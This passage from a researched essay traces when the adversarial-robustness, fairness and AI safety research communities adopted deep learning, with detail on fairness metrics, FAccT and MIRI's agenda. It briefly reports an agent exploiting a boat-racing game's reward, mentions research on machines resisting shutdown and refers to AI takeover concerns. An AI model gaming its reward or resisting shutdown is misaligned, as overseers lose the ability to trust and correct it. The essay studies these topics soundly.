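The best-known such measure is equal opportunity, which requires that qualified people have the same chance of approval in every group. Suppose a bank considers 200 applicants from each of two groups, and 100 in each group are qualified, meaning they would repay a loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants approved | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
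| Unqualified applicants approved | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| All applicants approved | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

A qualified applicant has an 80% chance of approval in group A and a 60% chance in group B. The gap is 20 percentage points, so the bank fails the test. The calculation uses only each applicant's group, whether they were qualified and what the bank decided. The same decisions would produce the same gap whether a loan officer, a naive Bayes classifier or a deep network made them.

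The bank fails equal opportunity, the rule Cole proposed in 1973, but passes Thorndike's rule, which compares the number of people approved with the number qualified. That ratio is 100 to 100 in both groups. The bank also approves half the applicants from each group, so it passes the simpler test of equal approval rates. People who disagree about whether the bank is fair are disagreeing about what fairness requires, which they can debate without knowing how its model works.

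*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, NIPS 2016) gave the rule its current name and showed how to satisfy it without retraining the model. The bank keeps its existing score but sets a separate cut-off for each group. In the example, it could lower the cut-off for group B until it approved 80 of the 100 qualified applicants. It would probably also approve more than 40 unqualified ones and lose money on them. Hardt and colleagues illustrated the method with credit scores and didn't need the formula behind the scores.

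Equal opportunity is hard to measure because some of the necessary data is missing. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it doesn't know how many of the applicants it rejected were qualified. The industrial psychologist Robert Guion saw a version of this problem in 1966, when he defined unfair hiring. An employer can observe whether someone succeeds in a job, but not how likely they were to succeed beforehand. Even if researchers know the size of the gap between groups, they may well need to look inside the model to find its cause.

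The data these researchers used was another reason to do without neural networks. Two of their standard data sets are German Credit, with 1,000 loan applicants, and Adult Income, with about 45,000 people from the 1994 US census. Both are tables with at most 20 facts about each person, such as age, job and marital status. Deep networks had their early successes on photographs and speech, where a model has to find useful patterns in thousands of raw numbers. In a small table, the columns already contain the useful facts, and logistic regression often does about as well as a deep network.

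### Neural networks, 2015 to 2018

Fairness researchers first used neural networks to hide information. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky, Li and colleagues, including Zemel, 2015) replaced the prototypes with networks. One network, the encoder, turns the facts about a person into a short list of numbers. Another, the decoder, is trained to reconstruct the facts from that list and the person's group. Because the decoder receives the group separately, there is less need for the list to include it. An extra penalty makes the lists for the two groups statistically similar. The team tested this on German Credit, Adult Income and a set of health records, the same kinds of data as in 2013.

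Edwards and Storkey (2015) had the same aim in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, which also came out that November. They trained a second network, the adversary, to predict a person's group from the encoder's output, while training the encoder to make those predictions wrong. If even a well-trained adversary does no better than chance, a bank that uses only the encoder's output should find it hard to discriminate, deliberately or not. The guarantee depends on the adversary's strength, because a stronger one might still detect the group. The idea of training two networks against each other came from deep learning, where Goodfellow and others had used it in 2014 to generate images.

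A year later, researchers began to study biases that networks had picked up themselves. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang, Zou and colleagues (2016) examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, 300 in this case. The embeddings came from word2vec, a small network that Google had trained on news articles. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, and the differences between lists reflect relationships between words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives something close to "queen". The same arithmetic with "computer programmer" in place of "king" gives "homemaker".

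The researchers took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" and found the direction g in which the pairs mainly differ. They then removed that direction from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse":

new w = w − (w · g) g

The term w · g measures how far the word's list w points in the gender direction. Because g has length 1, the subtraction leaves a new list that doesn't point in that direction at all. Crowd workers judged 19% of the 150 leading analogies from the original embedding to be gender stereotypes, but only 6% after the correction. The team applied linear algebra to Google's finished embedding and didn't train a network of their own. Word2vec, the network that produced the embedding, isn't deep either, since it has a single hidden layer.

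*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by gender and skin type. IBM's program misclassified about 12% of the photographs overall, but 34.7% of the women with darker skin and only 0.3% of the men with lighter skin. None of the three programs misclassified more than 0.8% of the men with lighter skin.

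By 2018, companies usually built face-analysis programs with deep networks. Deep learning mattered to *Gender Shades* because it had made these programs good enough to sell, but the paper's method of testing them was much older. Buolamwini and Gebru saw only the programs' outputs, as Datta and colleagues had with Google's advertisements, and compared error rates between groups in a way that Cole would have recognised.

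These papers became influential, but most fairness researchers still worked on other things. Chouldechova and Roth surveyed the field in *A snapshot of the frontiers of fairness in machine learning* (2020), and none of the 65 titles in their reference list contains "neural" or "deep". Titles are only a rough guide, since the list includes Edwards and Storkey and three later papers on adversarial training. But a fairness researcher in those years was at least as likely to be proving a theorem about classifiers in general as working on neural networks.

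### From workshop to conference

The third workshop was held in New York in November 2016, and a blog, Nuit Blanche (2016), pointed readers to a livestream from New York University's law school. The organisers then started their own conference, which opened at the same law school on 23 February 2018. Its press release, FAT* (2018), announced over 450 attendees, 17 peer-reviewed papers and 6 tutorials, with work from computer science, statistics, the social sciences and law. The conference is now called FAccT.

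Machine learning was only part of the 2018 conference's programme. FAccT's list of that year's chairs puts it in a single track with statistics, data mining, language processing and computer vision. *Gender Shades* appeared at the conference, but the two award-winning papers were a theoretical analysis of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy and a case study of a risk score for child-abuse reports in Pennsylvania. One tutorial taught people how to audit models without seeing inside them. Fairness researchers still published at NIPS and ICML, and FAT/ML (2018) called for papers for a fifth workshop, in Stockholm that July.

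*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022), written by five researchers, three of them long involved with FAccT, classified 224 papers from 2018 to 2021. It found that 69% dealt with fairness, against 26% each for transparency and accountability. It labelled 61.3% of the papers as science or engineering and 29.7% as humanities, social science or arts. In its map of which papers cite one another, two of the ten largest clusters were about bias in word embeddings and bias in computer vision, and the most-cited papers in them were those by Bolukbasi and colleagues and by Buolamwini and Gebru.

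However, the most popular data sets were still tables. Of 75 papers that used a ready-made data set, 18.7% used Adult Income, 17.3% used COMPAS records and 10.7% used German Credit. In 2021 a newcomer could still do mainstream fairness research without training a deep network.

Laufer and colleagues also surveyed FAccT's authors, reviewers and organisers. Only 60 of the 918 people they wrote to replied, so the answers may not be typical. On average, respondents gave FAccT 3.95 out of 5 for exposing its members to ideas from other disciplines, but 3.11 for improving peer review by drawing reviewers from many fields. They rated the development of new algorithms fairly high for intellectual merit but lower for its effect on the world.

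Some of them thought the separate conference had drawbacks. One feared that it would "isolat[e] people who are concerned with values-oriented work" from mainstream computer science. Others worried about large technology companies' influence on it. Members also disagreed about how technical the conference should be. One complained of never having read a FAccT paper unrelated to machine learning, while another had heard people speak of engineers with "true disdain". Both complaints could be fair, since a conference can publish mostly technical papers even if many of its members distrust them.

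These figures end in 2021, before ChatGPT made language models a consumer product, so they can't show how much of FAccT's work in 2025 and 2026 deals with such models, though some of it certainly does. The FAccT paper *Characterizing Bias* (Lyu, Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 large language models for differences between simplified Chinese, used in mainland China, and traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan. When the researchers described an object that has different names in the two places, most models favoured the mainland name. Asked to choose whom to hire from a list of names, the models tended to favour names in traditional characters. The models were among the largest neural networks in use, and the researchers assessed them by counting their answers.

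## How much later did AI safety researchers turn to deep learning?

AI safety researchers published their first experiments on deep networks 50 months after AlexNet's win in October 2012 if a blog post counts, and 56 months after it if only papers do. Adversarial-examples researchers had done so after 14 months and fairness researchers after 37. Counting only papers, AI safety researchers were three and a half years behind the first group and about a year and a half behind the second. The gap also depends on who counts as an AI safety researcher, and under some definitions there is no gap.

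### The lags

For a work that came out in month M of year Y, the lag in months is

lag = 12 × (Y − 2012) + (M − 10)

Szegedy and colleagues released their paper on adversarial examples in December 2013, which gives 12 × 1 + 2 = 14 months. The table shows the same calculation for each community and level of engagement.

| Community | Discusses deep learning | First experiments on deep networks | Such experiments are the norm |
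|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 14 at the latest (December 2013) | 14 (December 2013) | About 51 to 62 (during 2017) |
| Fairness research | 37 at the latest (November 2015) | 37 (November 2015) | Over 110 (not by the end of 2021) |
| AI safety | 44 at the latest (June 2016) | 50 (blog post, December 2016) or 56 (paper, June 2017) | Over 62 (not by the end of 2017) |

Each date is when the work first became public, usually as a preprint. Toner and Acharya use conference dates, so they place the paper by Szegedy and colleagues in 2014. Using conference dates changes little here. The lags for the first experimental papers become 18 months for adversarial examples, 43 for fairness and 62 for AI safety. AI safety then trails adversarial examples by 44 months instead of 42, and fairness by 19 months either way.

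The 14-month figure for adversarial examples is the most reliable. Biggio and colleagues had attacked a neural network three months earlier, but it had only one hidden layer.

Fairness researchers' use of deep learning dates to two 2015 papers, *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* by Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, and *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* by Edwards and Storkey. Both teams trained deep networks to hide a person's group. Edwards and Storkey described the other paper as concurrent with theirs. None of the earlier fair classifiers they listed used neural networks, which is good evidence that nobody had tried this before, but the list was short and an earlier experiment may exist.

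Both papers covered more than fairness. Louizos and colleagues treated fairness as one case of removing unwanted information from data, and also tested their method on Amazon reviews and photographs of faces. Edwards and Storkey also used their method to erase surnames from pictures. If a community's first experiment must come from someone devoted to its cause, the same requirement applies to these papers. Louizos and colleagues probably meet it, because one of them, Richard Zemel, had been working on fairness since at least 2012.

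The June 2016 entry for AI safety is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, which discussed how trained systems might go wrong but reported no experiments. Toner and Acharya describe it as an attempt by AI researchers to turn philosophical worries into technical problems that their colleagues could work on. June 2016 is late for a first discussion, and earlier ones probably exist in books and forum posts. The participant in Open Philanthropy's 2013 conversation who expected machine learning to reach human-level AI first was speaking only 12 months after AlexNet, but that was a remark, not research.

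In December 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI published a short blog post, *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, about an agent that had learned to exploit the scoring of a boat-racing game. It gave few technical details. The first full paper was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, June 2017), which trained agents on people's judgements of their behaviour. Its authors clearly belonged to the AI safety community. Amodei was a co-author, and Paul Christiano had earlier worked with MIRI researchers on mathematical logic.

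The last column of the table is a matter of judgement. Toner and Acharya found that research on robustness grew slowly from around 2015 and then rapidly from around 2017. By then, a newcomer to adversarial machine learning would have expected to attack a deep network, but even in 2021 fairness researchers did not expect to work on one.

The shift to deep learning is harder to date in AI safety than in the other two fields, because in 2017 AI safety researchers were still publishing too little to show a clear norm. Many of them now work at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, where experiments on large networks are routine. AI safety may therefore have reached the third level before fairness research did, although it started later.

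### How the definitions change the answer

Toner and Acharya include adversarial examples among the topics that make up AI safety. By that definition, Szegedy and colleagues were working on AI safety in December 2013, so the lag is 14 months and there may be no gap at all.

Defining AI safety by topic also brings in many roboticists who had no particular interest in preventing a catastrophe. Toner and Acharya include reward learning, in which a machine works out what people want from their behaviour or feedback. This is close to what Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. However, the three most-cited papers in that area date from 2000, 2004 and 2009, well before the deep-learning boom, and much of the research aims to make robots more responsive to individual users. Toner and Acharya themselves found it an awkward fit with AI safety.

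A definition by motive excludes them, but then it matters when a person had the motive. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, who had helped write the 2013 paper on adversarial examples, became a leader of an OpenAI team that was trying to control AI systems much smarter than people. Counting him as an AI safety researcher in 2013 would again reduce the lag to 14 months, but it would be a mistake because nothing in the paper suggests that he was worried about such systems at the time.

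Shane Legg is a harder case. He co-founded DeepMind, and in a 2011 interview he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. In February 2015 he co-authored DeepMind's *Nature* paper on a deep network that learned to play Atari games. Counting any deep-network experiment that a member of the community helped to run would make AI safety's lag at most 28 months, which is shorter than the lag for fairness. But the paper was about making an agent more capable, and preventing severe harm may not have been Legg's main motive. The table includes only work that both involved a member of the community and addressed a safety question, a stricter criterion that makes AI safety look later.

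October 2012 is also a better starting point for some fields than for others. AlexNet classified photographs, so it was immediately useful to people who study errors in image classifiers. AI safety researchers worry mainly about agents, which choose actions, and deep networks were of little use to them until DeepMind released its first results on Atari games in December 2013. The lag for AI safety, counted from that release, is 36 months to the blog post and 42 to the paper.

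Fairness researchers' delay is also shorter if it is measured from when their field formed. They had hardly begun to meet as a community in 2012, and they held their first workshop at NIPS in December 2014. Their first experiments on deep networks followed 11 months later. The Singularity Institute, by contrast, had existed for twelve years when AlexNet won the ImageNet competition.

Whether we count blog posts or only papers changes the date by only six months. Whether we define the community by topic or by motive matters more. The usual complaint about AI safety concerns people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who worried about advanced AI long before 2012, so we should test it using the definition by motive. By that definition, AI safety researchers turned to deep learning later than the other two communities, but only one to two years after fairness researchers. That is roughly how long a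 doctoral student might need to learn a new method and publish something with it.

### How large the fields were

In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) counted documents on AI alignment and found that the field grew from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022. Their collection contained 707 research preprints and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers publish and discuss their work.

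The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University estimated that researchers published 31,270 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022, about 44 times the number of preprints that Kirchner and colleagues collected. The totals differ mainly because ETO defines AI safety more broadly. It counts research directly related to making AI systems do their intended jobs with few harmful side effects, which includes a great deal of ordinary engineering.

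| Count | What it covers | Number of works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | AI alignment, up to 2022 | 707 preprints and 2,138 forum posts | Posts and papers are not equivalent units |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Mainly peer-reviewed safety research, up to November 2023 | 383 | Leaves out forums and most preprints |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Safety and ethics, up to July 2025 | 1,780 on safety and 1,770 on ethics | Leaves out blog posts |
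| Toner and Acharya | Robustness, interpretability and reward learning, up to 2021 | 15,197 | Many authors had other motives |
| ETO | AI safety, 2017 to 2022 | 31,270 | Very broad definition |

The numbers for safety and ethics are nearly equal because of how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected the papers. For ethics, they took everything from two conferences, FAccT and AIES. Safety had no such conference, so they started with the 383 papers from their earlier review and added 1,397 from 35 organisations and some individual researchers. Including more organisations or a third ethics conference would have changed the balance.

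None of these counts measures fairness research separately. If the 69% share that Laufer and colleagues found at FAccT also held after 2021, about 650 of the 937 FAccT papers in the collection were about fairness. This is a minimum for the field, because fairness researchers also published at AIES, NIPS and ICML.

Adversarial robustness was a much larger field than AI safety in the narrow sense. Toner and Acharya used a map of science that groups papers by citation links, and found three groups on robustness with 6,154 papers in total. After reading samples, they estimated that between 79% and 96% of each group was relevant, or about 5,600 papers overall. A separate group on the risks and future of AI had 1,268 papers, of which they judged only 41% relevant, or about 520. By this measure, robustness research was roughly eleven times as large, though the relevance estimates could be off by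 ten percentage points.

The same map gives some evidence of how close AI safety was to machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was the second most-cited work in the group on risks and futures. The others in the top four were Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*, all books about the long-term future of AI. Machine-learning researchers had written *Concrete Problems* for other machine-learning researchers, yet five years later its citations still placed it with these books rather than with research on robustness or reward learning.

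The groups on robustness contained almost no papers from before 2014, so the count probably leaves out much of the older security branch. The first deep-learning papers didn't cite that branch, so a map based on citations would tend to separate the two.

### What the counts miss

Before 2017, much AI safety work appeared in forum posts and MIRI's own technical reports, so it is easy to miss. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and warned that this made their review incomplete. In a later study, they collected papers from MIRI but excluded blog posts, which usually lack the details needed for such an analysis. Kirchner and colleagues included the Alignment Forum, but it opened only in 2018.

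Peer-reviewed papers give an incomplete and distorted picture of the community. The 383 papers in the review came from a search of AI research for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The risk they addressed most often was noisy or unusual data, and the one they addressed least often was undesirable behaviour, which includes a machine resisting being switched off. AI safety researchers in the narrow sense had thought about that problem for years, but mostly outside peer-reviewed papers.

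Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly in preprints. Three-quarters of the documents they collected were forum posts. Someone who looked only at the preprints would therefore overestimate how much of the community was running experiments. But a forum post can be a few paragraphs long, so counting posts overstates the amount of theory.

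Finding an earlier work could only shorten the lags. The first column of the table is the most likely to change, because an old forum post could easily contain a few paragraphs about deep learning. An unknown experiment from before December 2016 is less likely, because training a deep network took skill and computing power, and a researcher who did that work would normally want to publish the result. But the boat-racing experiment appeared only as a blog post, so a search limited to papers would have missed it.

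A community's size also affects its lag. Suppose that in two communities, one paper in 50 describes an experiment on a deep network. A community that publishes 200 papers a year will produce its first such paper after about three months, while one that publishes 20 will take about two and a half years, even though its members are just as interested in deep learning. As late as 2017, AI safety researchers published fewer than 20 articles a year, so part of their lag may reflect how few of them there were.

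The size of the field can't explain why work on adversarial examples came first. Hardly anyone studied them in 2013, and the first paper was by people whose job was already to train deep networks. Size also doesn't obviously explain the difference between AI safety and fairness, since fairness was also a small field in 2015.

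## Did members' training and publication venues draw the other two communities to neural networks?

Experiments on adversarial examples began so early largely because of the researchers' training and workplaces. "Intriguing properties of neural networks", the first paper on adversarial examples in deep networks, had seven authors, all of whom worked at places where people were already training such networks. Training and workplace explain less about fairness researchers, who published at the same conferences but mostly used simpler models.

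### The case for training and workplace

In 2013, few people had the skills, graphics processor and code needed to run an experiment on a deep network. If training and workplace determined who started early, researchers only needed to be in a department where they could get these, whether or not they had a view about the future of AI.

This explanation also fits the order in which the three communities began working on deep learning. The people who found adversarial examples in deep networks came first, and training such networks was their job. Fairness researchers, many of whom worked in machine learning without specialising in neural networks, came second. AI safety researchers, who mostly worked outside machine learning, came last. But three communities can come in only six orders, so a false theory would have a one in six chance of predicting the right one.

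The table covers Szegedy and his six co-authors on the 2013 paper, the two organisers of the 2014 fairness workshop, and Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, who wrote MIRI's 2014 research agenda.

| Person | Training and earlier work | Employer or university at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Christian Szegedy | Research at Bonn, then at Cadence, which makes chip-design software | Google |
| Ilya Sutskever | Doctorate on neural networks, Toronto | Google |
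| Dumitru Erhan | Doctorate on deep networks, Montreal | Google |
| Ian Goodfellow | Stanford, then a doctorate on deep learning, Montreal | Montreal |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Doctoral student in deep learning | New York University |
| Joan Bruna | Doctorate in applied mathematics, École Polytechnique | New York University |
| Rob Fergus | Doctorate in computer vision, Oxford | New York University and Facebook |
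| Moritz Hardt | Doctorate in theoretical computer science, Princeton | IBM Research |
| Solon Barocas | Doctorate in media and communication, New York University | Princeton |
| Nate Soares | Computer science, then software engineering at Google | MIRI |
| Benja Fallenstein | Mathematics | MIRI |

The first seven people's workplaces link them to neural networks more consistently than their training does. Google, Facebook, Montreal and New York University all had groups working on deep networks, but only four of the seven had specialised in them as students. Goodfellow, who is typical of the four, took his doctorate under Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ian Goodfellow* recounts. Szegedy, by contrast, worked at Cadence until 2010 and then at Google as a software engineer, according to DeepAI's short profile, *Christian Szegedy*. Yet Scale AI's *Christian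 Szegedy* credits him personally with discovering adversarial examples.

Like Szegedy, Soares had been a software engineer at Google and had no doctorate in neural networks. Szegedy stayed and worked with people who trained neural networks, while Soares left for MIRI and wrote about logic and decision theory. Their later work differed as one would expect from where they worked. But Soares chose MIRI because he was worried about advanced AI, so the comparison can't separate the effect of his workplace from that of his beliefs.

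The table also has a built-in bias. Anyone who publishes an experiment on a deep network must have been able to run one, so they will nearly always have the right skills or colleagues. A fairer test would be to start with people who had those advantages and look at what they went on to study.

### How a venue can steer research

A conference paper on a new method usually has to show an improvement on older ones. The easiest way is to use the same data as everyone else, copy the earlier results into a table and add a row for the new method. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, writes that mainstream AI has tied progress to public benchmarks of this kind, and gives ImageNet as an example. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* contrasts AI research with fields where researchers reach agreement gradually through peer review and citation, and its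 subtitle links benchmarking to a "deep learning monoculture".

Szegedy and colleagues used standard collections of photographs and handwritten digits, so other researchers could check their result or try to improve on it.

Fairness researchers also shared data, but theirs came in small tables that simple models already handled well. Reusing data therefore gave them little reason to work on deep networks, though it encouraged adversarial-robustness researchers to do so.

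Reviewers also influence researchers, because they tend to ask for whatever papers in their area normally contain, and authors who expect this run the experiments before submitting. A documented example is the NeurIPS reproducibility programme, which, according to Navaie, requires authors to supply code, data and hyperparameters (settings a researcher picks before training, such as the number of layers). Someone whose paper consists of a theorem has little to supply. However, the programme began in 2019, so it isn't evidence of what reviewers wanted in 2014. Reviewers in the earlier period did accept work that didn't need a neural network, such as the equal-opportunity paper by Hardt, Price and Srebro, which NIPS published in 2016.

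Navaie thinks mainstream standards suit safety research badly. Machine-learning researchers usually report average performance, and 99.9% is an excellent score. Safety researchers need to know about the other 0.1%, because one failure could be catastrophic. This difference might have put some of them off machine-learning conferences, although researchers on adversarial examples also study the worst case and did very well there. Those researchers had the advantage of being able to define a worst case precisely and search for it on a computer.

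Students also affect which subjects grow. A doctoral student needs a problem that takes months to solve and a conference that will publish the solution. An unexplained failure in a popular model is ideal because the student can reproduce it with public data and propose a fix. Goodfellow was at Montreal when he co-wrote the 2013 paper, and a year later he was lead author of the follow-up that proposed an explanation and a defence.

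Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network computes its answers, is a clearer example. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described why academics who work on language models were taking it up: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza" (quoted in Transformer). These academics already worked with neural networks, so the students changed topics but kept their basic method.

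Finally, people who build models notice when the models behave oddly. Szegedy and colleagues reported both adversarial examples and a finding about the units in a network's upper layers. Researchers used to interpret a unit by looking at the images that activated it most, and might conclude that it detected white flowers, for example. Szegedy and colleagues found no difference between single units and random combinations of units, which undermined the idea that each unit has its own meaning. A researcher who never examined the inside of a trained network would have been unlikely to come across either finding.

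Employers and reviewers can both steer research, because researchers may never do work they expect to be blocked or rejected. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that lawyers, policy staff and communications staff scrutinized papers before release, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. The employee was describing a company with products to protect, but a researcher who expects NeurIPS to reject a paper faces a similar choice.

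### Fairness researchers at the same conferences

Richard Zemel's work suggests that training and location were not enough to draw fairness researchers to deep learning early. He is the best test because he had written his doctorate under Geoffrey Hinton and, in 2013, was a professor in Hinton's department at Toronto. He was unusually well placed to train a deep network, but the fair classifier that he and his colleagues published that year didn't use one. More than two years passed before he co-authored a fairness paper that did.

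The organisers of the 2014 workshop fit the theory better. Hardt came from theoretical computer science and Barocas from the study of media, and they asked machine-learning researchers about classifiers in general. Hanna Wallach, one of their speakers, was a machine-learning researcher. Microsoft Research reports that she had moved into computational social science, which uses computers to analyse data about society. She had stayed within machine learning, but her new subject led her to questions about data and society rather than deeper networks.

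Where fairness researchers trained and published seems to explain why they worked on machine learning much better than it explains when they turned to deep learning. Deep learning was still only one of several approaches at NIPS in 2014, so fairness researchers who used logistic regression were doing what many others at the conference did. Their choice therefore fits the explanation, but it also weakens it, because the explanation then predicts only that researchers will use some method their colleagues respect. In 2014 that could have been a support vector machine, a proof or a deep network.

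Fairness researchers started working on deep learning only about a year and a half before AI safety researchers, so being part of the machine learning community can't have sped them up by more than that. The adversarial-examples researchers had a longer lead, but they already specialised in neural networks. Specialising in neural networks seems to have mattered more than attending the same conferences as people who used them.

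### Shared conferences, separate co-authors

Communities can publish at the same conferences for years without merging. The best evidence is a co-authorship study by Roytburg and Miller, first released in December 2025. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI or machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three (FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning) specialise in ethics or safety.

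To find the relevant papers, the researchers drew up 114 phrases typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. They found 11,831 papers containing at least one of these phrases. In a test on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the false-positive rate was 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore gave the titles and abstracts to a language model, which kept 6,442 papers.

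Each paper then received a score:

score = safety phrases ÷ (safety phrases + ethics phrases)

Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its safety and ethics phrases that were safety phrases, so a paper with three safety phrases and one ethics phrase scored 0.75. They called a paper "pure" safety if it scored 1, "pure" ethics if it scored 0, and mixed otherwise, which gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They scored authors the same way and linked coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

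The headline figure of 83.1% is the share of links that stay within one field, known as homophily. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their links with one another, and ethics researchers had 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the fields counts against each of them but only once in the total. The three figures fit a network in which, of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 join one of each. If the same people had linked at random, about 51 of the 100 links would have stayed within a field.

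This arithmetic has no separate category for links to mixed authors, who made up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller must have either left those links out or assigned each mixed author to one side. If they left them out, the 83.1% figure excludes the people most likely to connect the two fields, and the real separation is smaller than it looks.

The safety group also combines two of the communities compared here, AI safety and adversarial robustness. Its list of phrases includes "AI robustness", "distributional shift" and "adversarial testing", and the instructions to the language model defined AI safety as including robustness. Someone who protects image classifiers against altered pixels could therefore count as a safety researcher without any interest in human extinction. The figure gives some indication of how separate ethics researchers, including those who work on fairness, are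 from this combined group, but it doesn't measure how often safety researchers like Yudkowsky's colleagues work with robustness researchers like Szegedy's.

Two of the study's other results are weaker than they first appear. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign of a fragile connection. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few people with very many co-authors. They also found that 16.9% of pairs of authors from different fields could reach each other in five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. By that measure, ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

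The separation between direct co-authors remains, and separate conferences don't seem to be the main reason for it. The three specialist conferences supplied only 1,461 of the 6,442 papers, so at least 1,413 pure safety papers and 1,498 pure ethics papers must have appeared at the general AI and language conferences, which both groups attend. Roytburg and Miller blame separate conferences, funders and university departments, but their data can't show how much each contributed.

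Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this situation "compartmentalized coexistence". Two groups attend the same meetings but hold separate sessions, or divide a project so that one handles fairness and the other alignment. They may also reinvent each other's ideas without citing them, much as deep-learning researchers did with older security work on adversarial examples.

It is one of four ways that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think safety and ethics researchers can deal with their disagreements. The groups can also attack each other's legitimacy or refuse to discuss their differences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer the fourth approach, "critical bridging", in which researchers state where they disagree and look for problems they can work on together. They think transparency, reproducibility and weak governance are good candidates because both groups already study them. They classify the four approaches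 but don't measure how common each one is.

### How the AI safety community forms its views

AI safety researchers have built substitutes for a conference, such as web forums and prize competitions. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues use an imaginary computer-science student to illustrate how people enter this community. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about AI. The student then decides to work on reducing AI's risks, joins a company that builds language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on forums.

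In this story, the student's beliefs lead to the job. If that is typical, researchers' outlooks partly determine where they work, so evidence that people at a certain employer hold certain views doesn't show that the employer caused those views. The student is invented, but Ahmed and her colleagues think the path resembles a common one.

Ahmed gave more detail in an interview on the philosophy podcast Overthink (*Episode 101*). Her group, which began its research in 2022, found that people came to AI safety mainly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, and sometimes from philosophy and physics. Many had read the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. They posted research on forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's work. Ahmed criticizes the community and calls many of its fears speculative, but her description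 of its habits largely agrees with what its own members say.

These habits can steer research as a conference does. Newcomers learn from a shared reading list which problems matter, and a prize gives them a reason to work on a particular one. The Alignment Forum also screens its members. Transformer reports that new members must first earn the trust of existing ones, for instance by writing good posts on LessWrong, and that a job in AI alignment isn't enough. The main difference from a conference is that forum readers may accept a post for its argument alone, so an author has less reason to train a network before publishing.

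Forums are also faster than conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time in AI. But outsiders may check work posted on forums less. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the system. He coded this small sample alone and didn't code mainstream papers for comparison.

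There is some evidence that AI safety researchers don't all think alike, although a closed community like theirs easily could. *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?* reports on interviews with 17 people in the field. Many held the traditional view that the main danger is a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected.

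All of this evidence comes from 2022 or later, when AI safety researchers were already running experiments on large neural networks. They were still posting on forums and had no established conference of their own, so publishing outside the machine-learning conferences can't have been enough to keep them away from deep learning. A bigger change was that many of them had moved to companies that build large networks.

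## What happened inside AI safety when the agenda, the people or the workplace changed?

In 2016 MIRI gave half of its researchers a new agenda on machine learning, but the work produced little. Over the following year other AI safety researchers, most of them at companies that trained deep networks, took up similar problems and made progress on one of them by experiment. Both groups were concerned about advanced AI, so concern can't explain the difference. Their skills and workplaces may explain it, but the two groups also disagreed about how hard it would be to make systems like today's safe.

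### MIRI's machine-learning programme

In May 2016 MIRI announced that half of its team, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, would spend most of their time on machine learning for at least the next year. Until then MIRI had taken no position on whether advanced AI would resemble present-day machine learning. But deep learning had achieved so much with fairly simple methods that MIRI wanted to study what would follow if such methods produced human-level AI. The team would spend the rest of its time on agent foundations, its older mathematical research on idealised reasoning.

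That summer, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, described eight problems. Some concern how to give a machine the right goal, and others concern how to limit the harm if the goal is slightly wrong.

One problem was how to make a system notice when its training examples don't settle a question. Taylor and colleagues illustrate it with an old story about an army network that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. Every Soviet tank in the training photographs stood in sunshine and every American tank under cloud, so the network had learned to measure brightness. It would have labelled an American tank in sunshine as Soviet. A safer system would notice that two rules fit the photographs and ask a person which was right.

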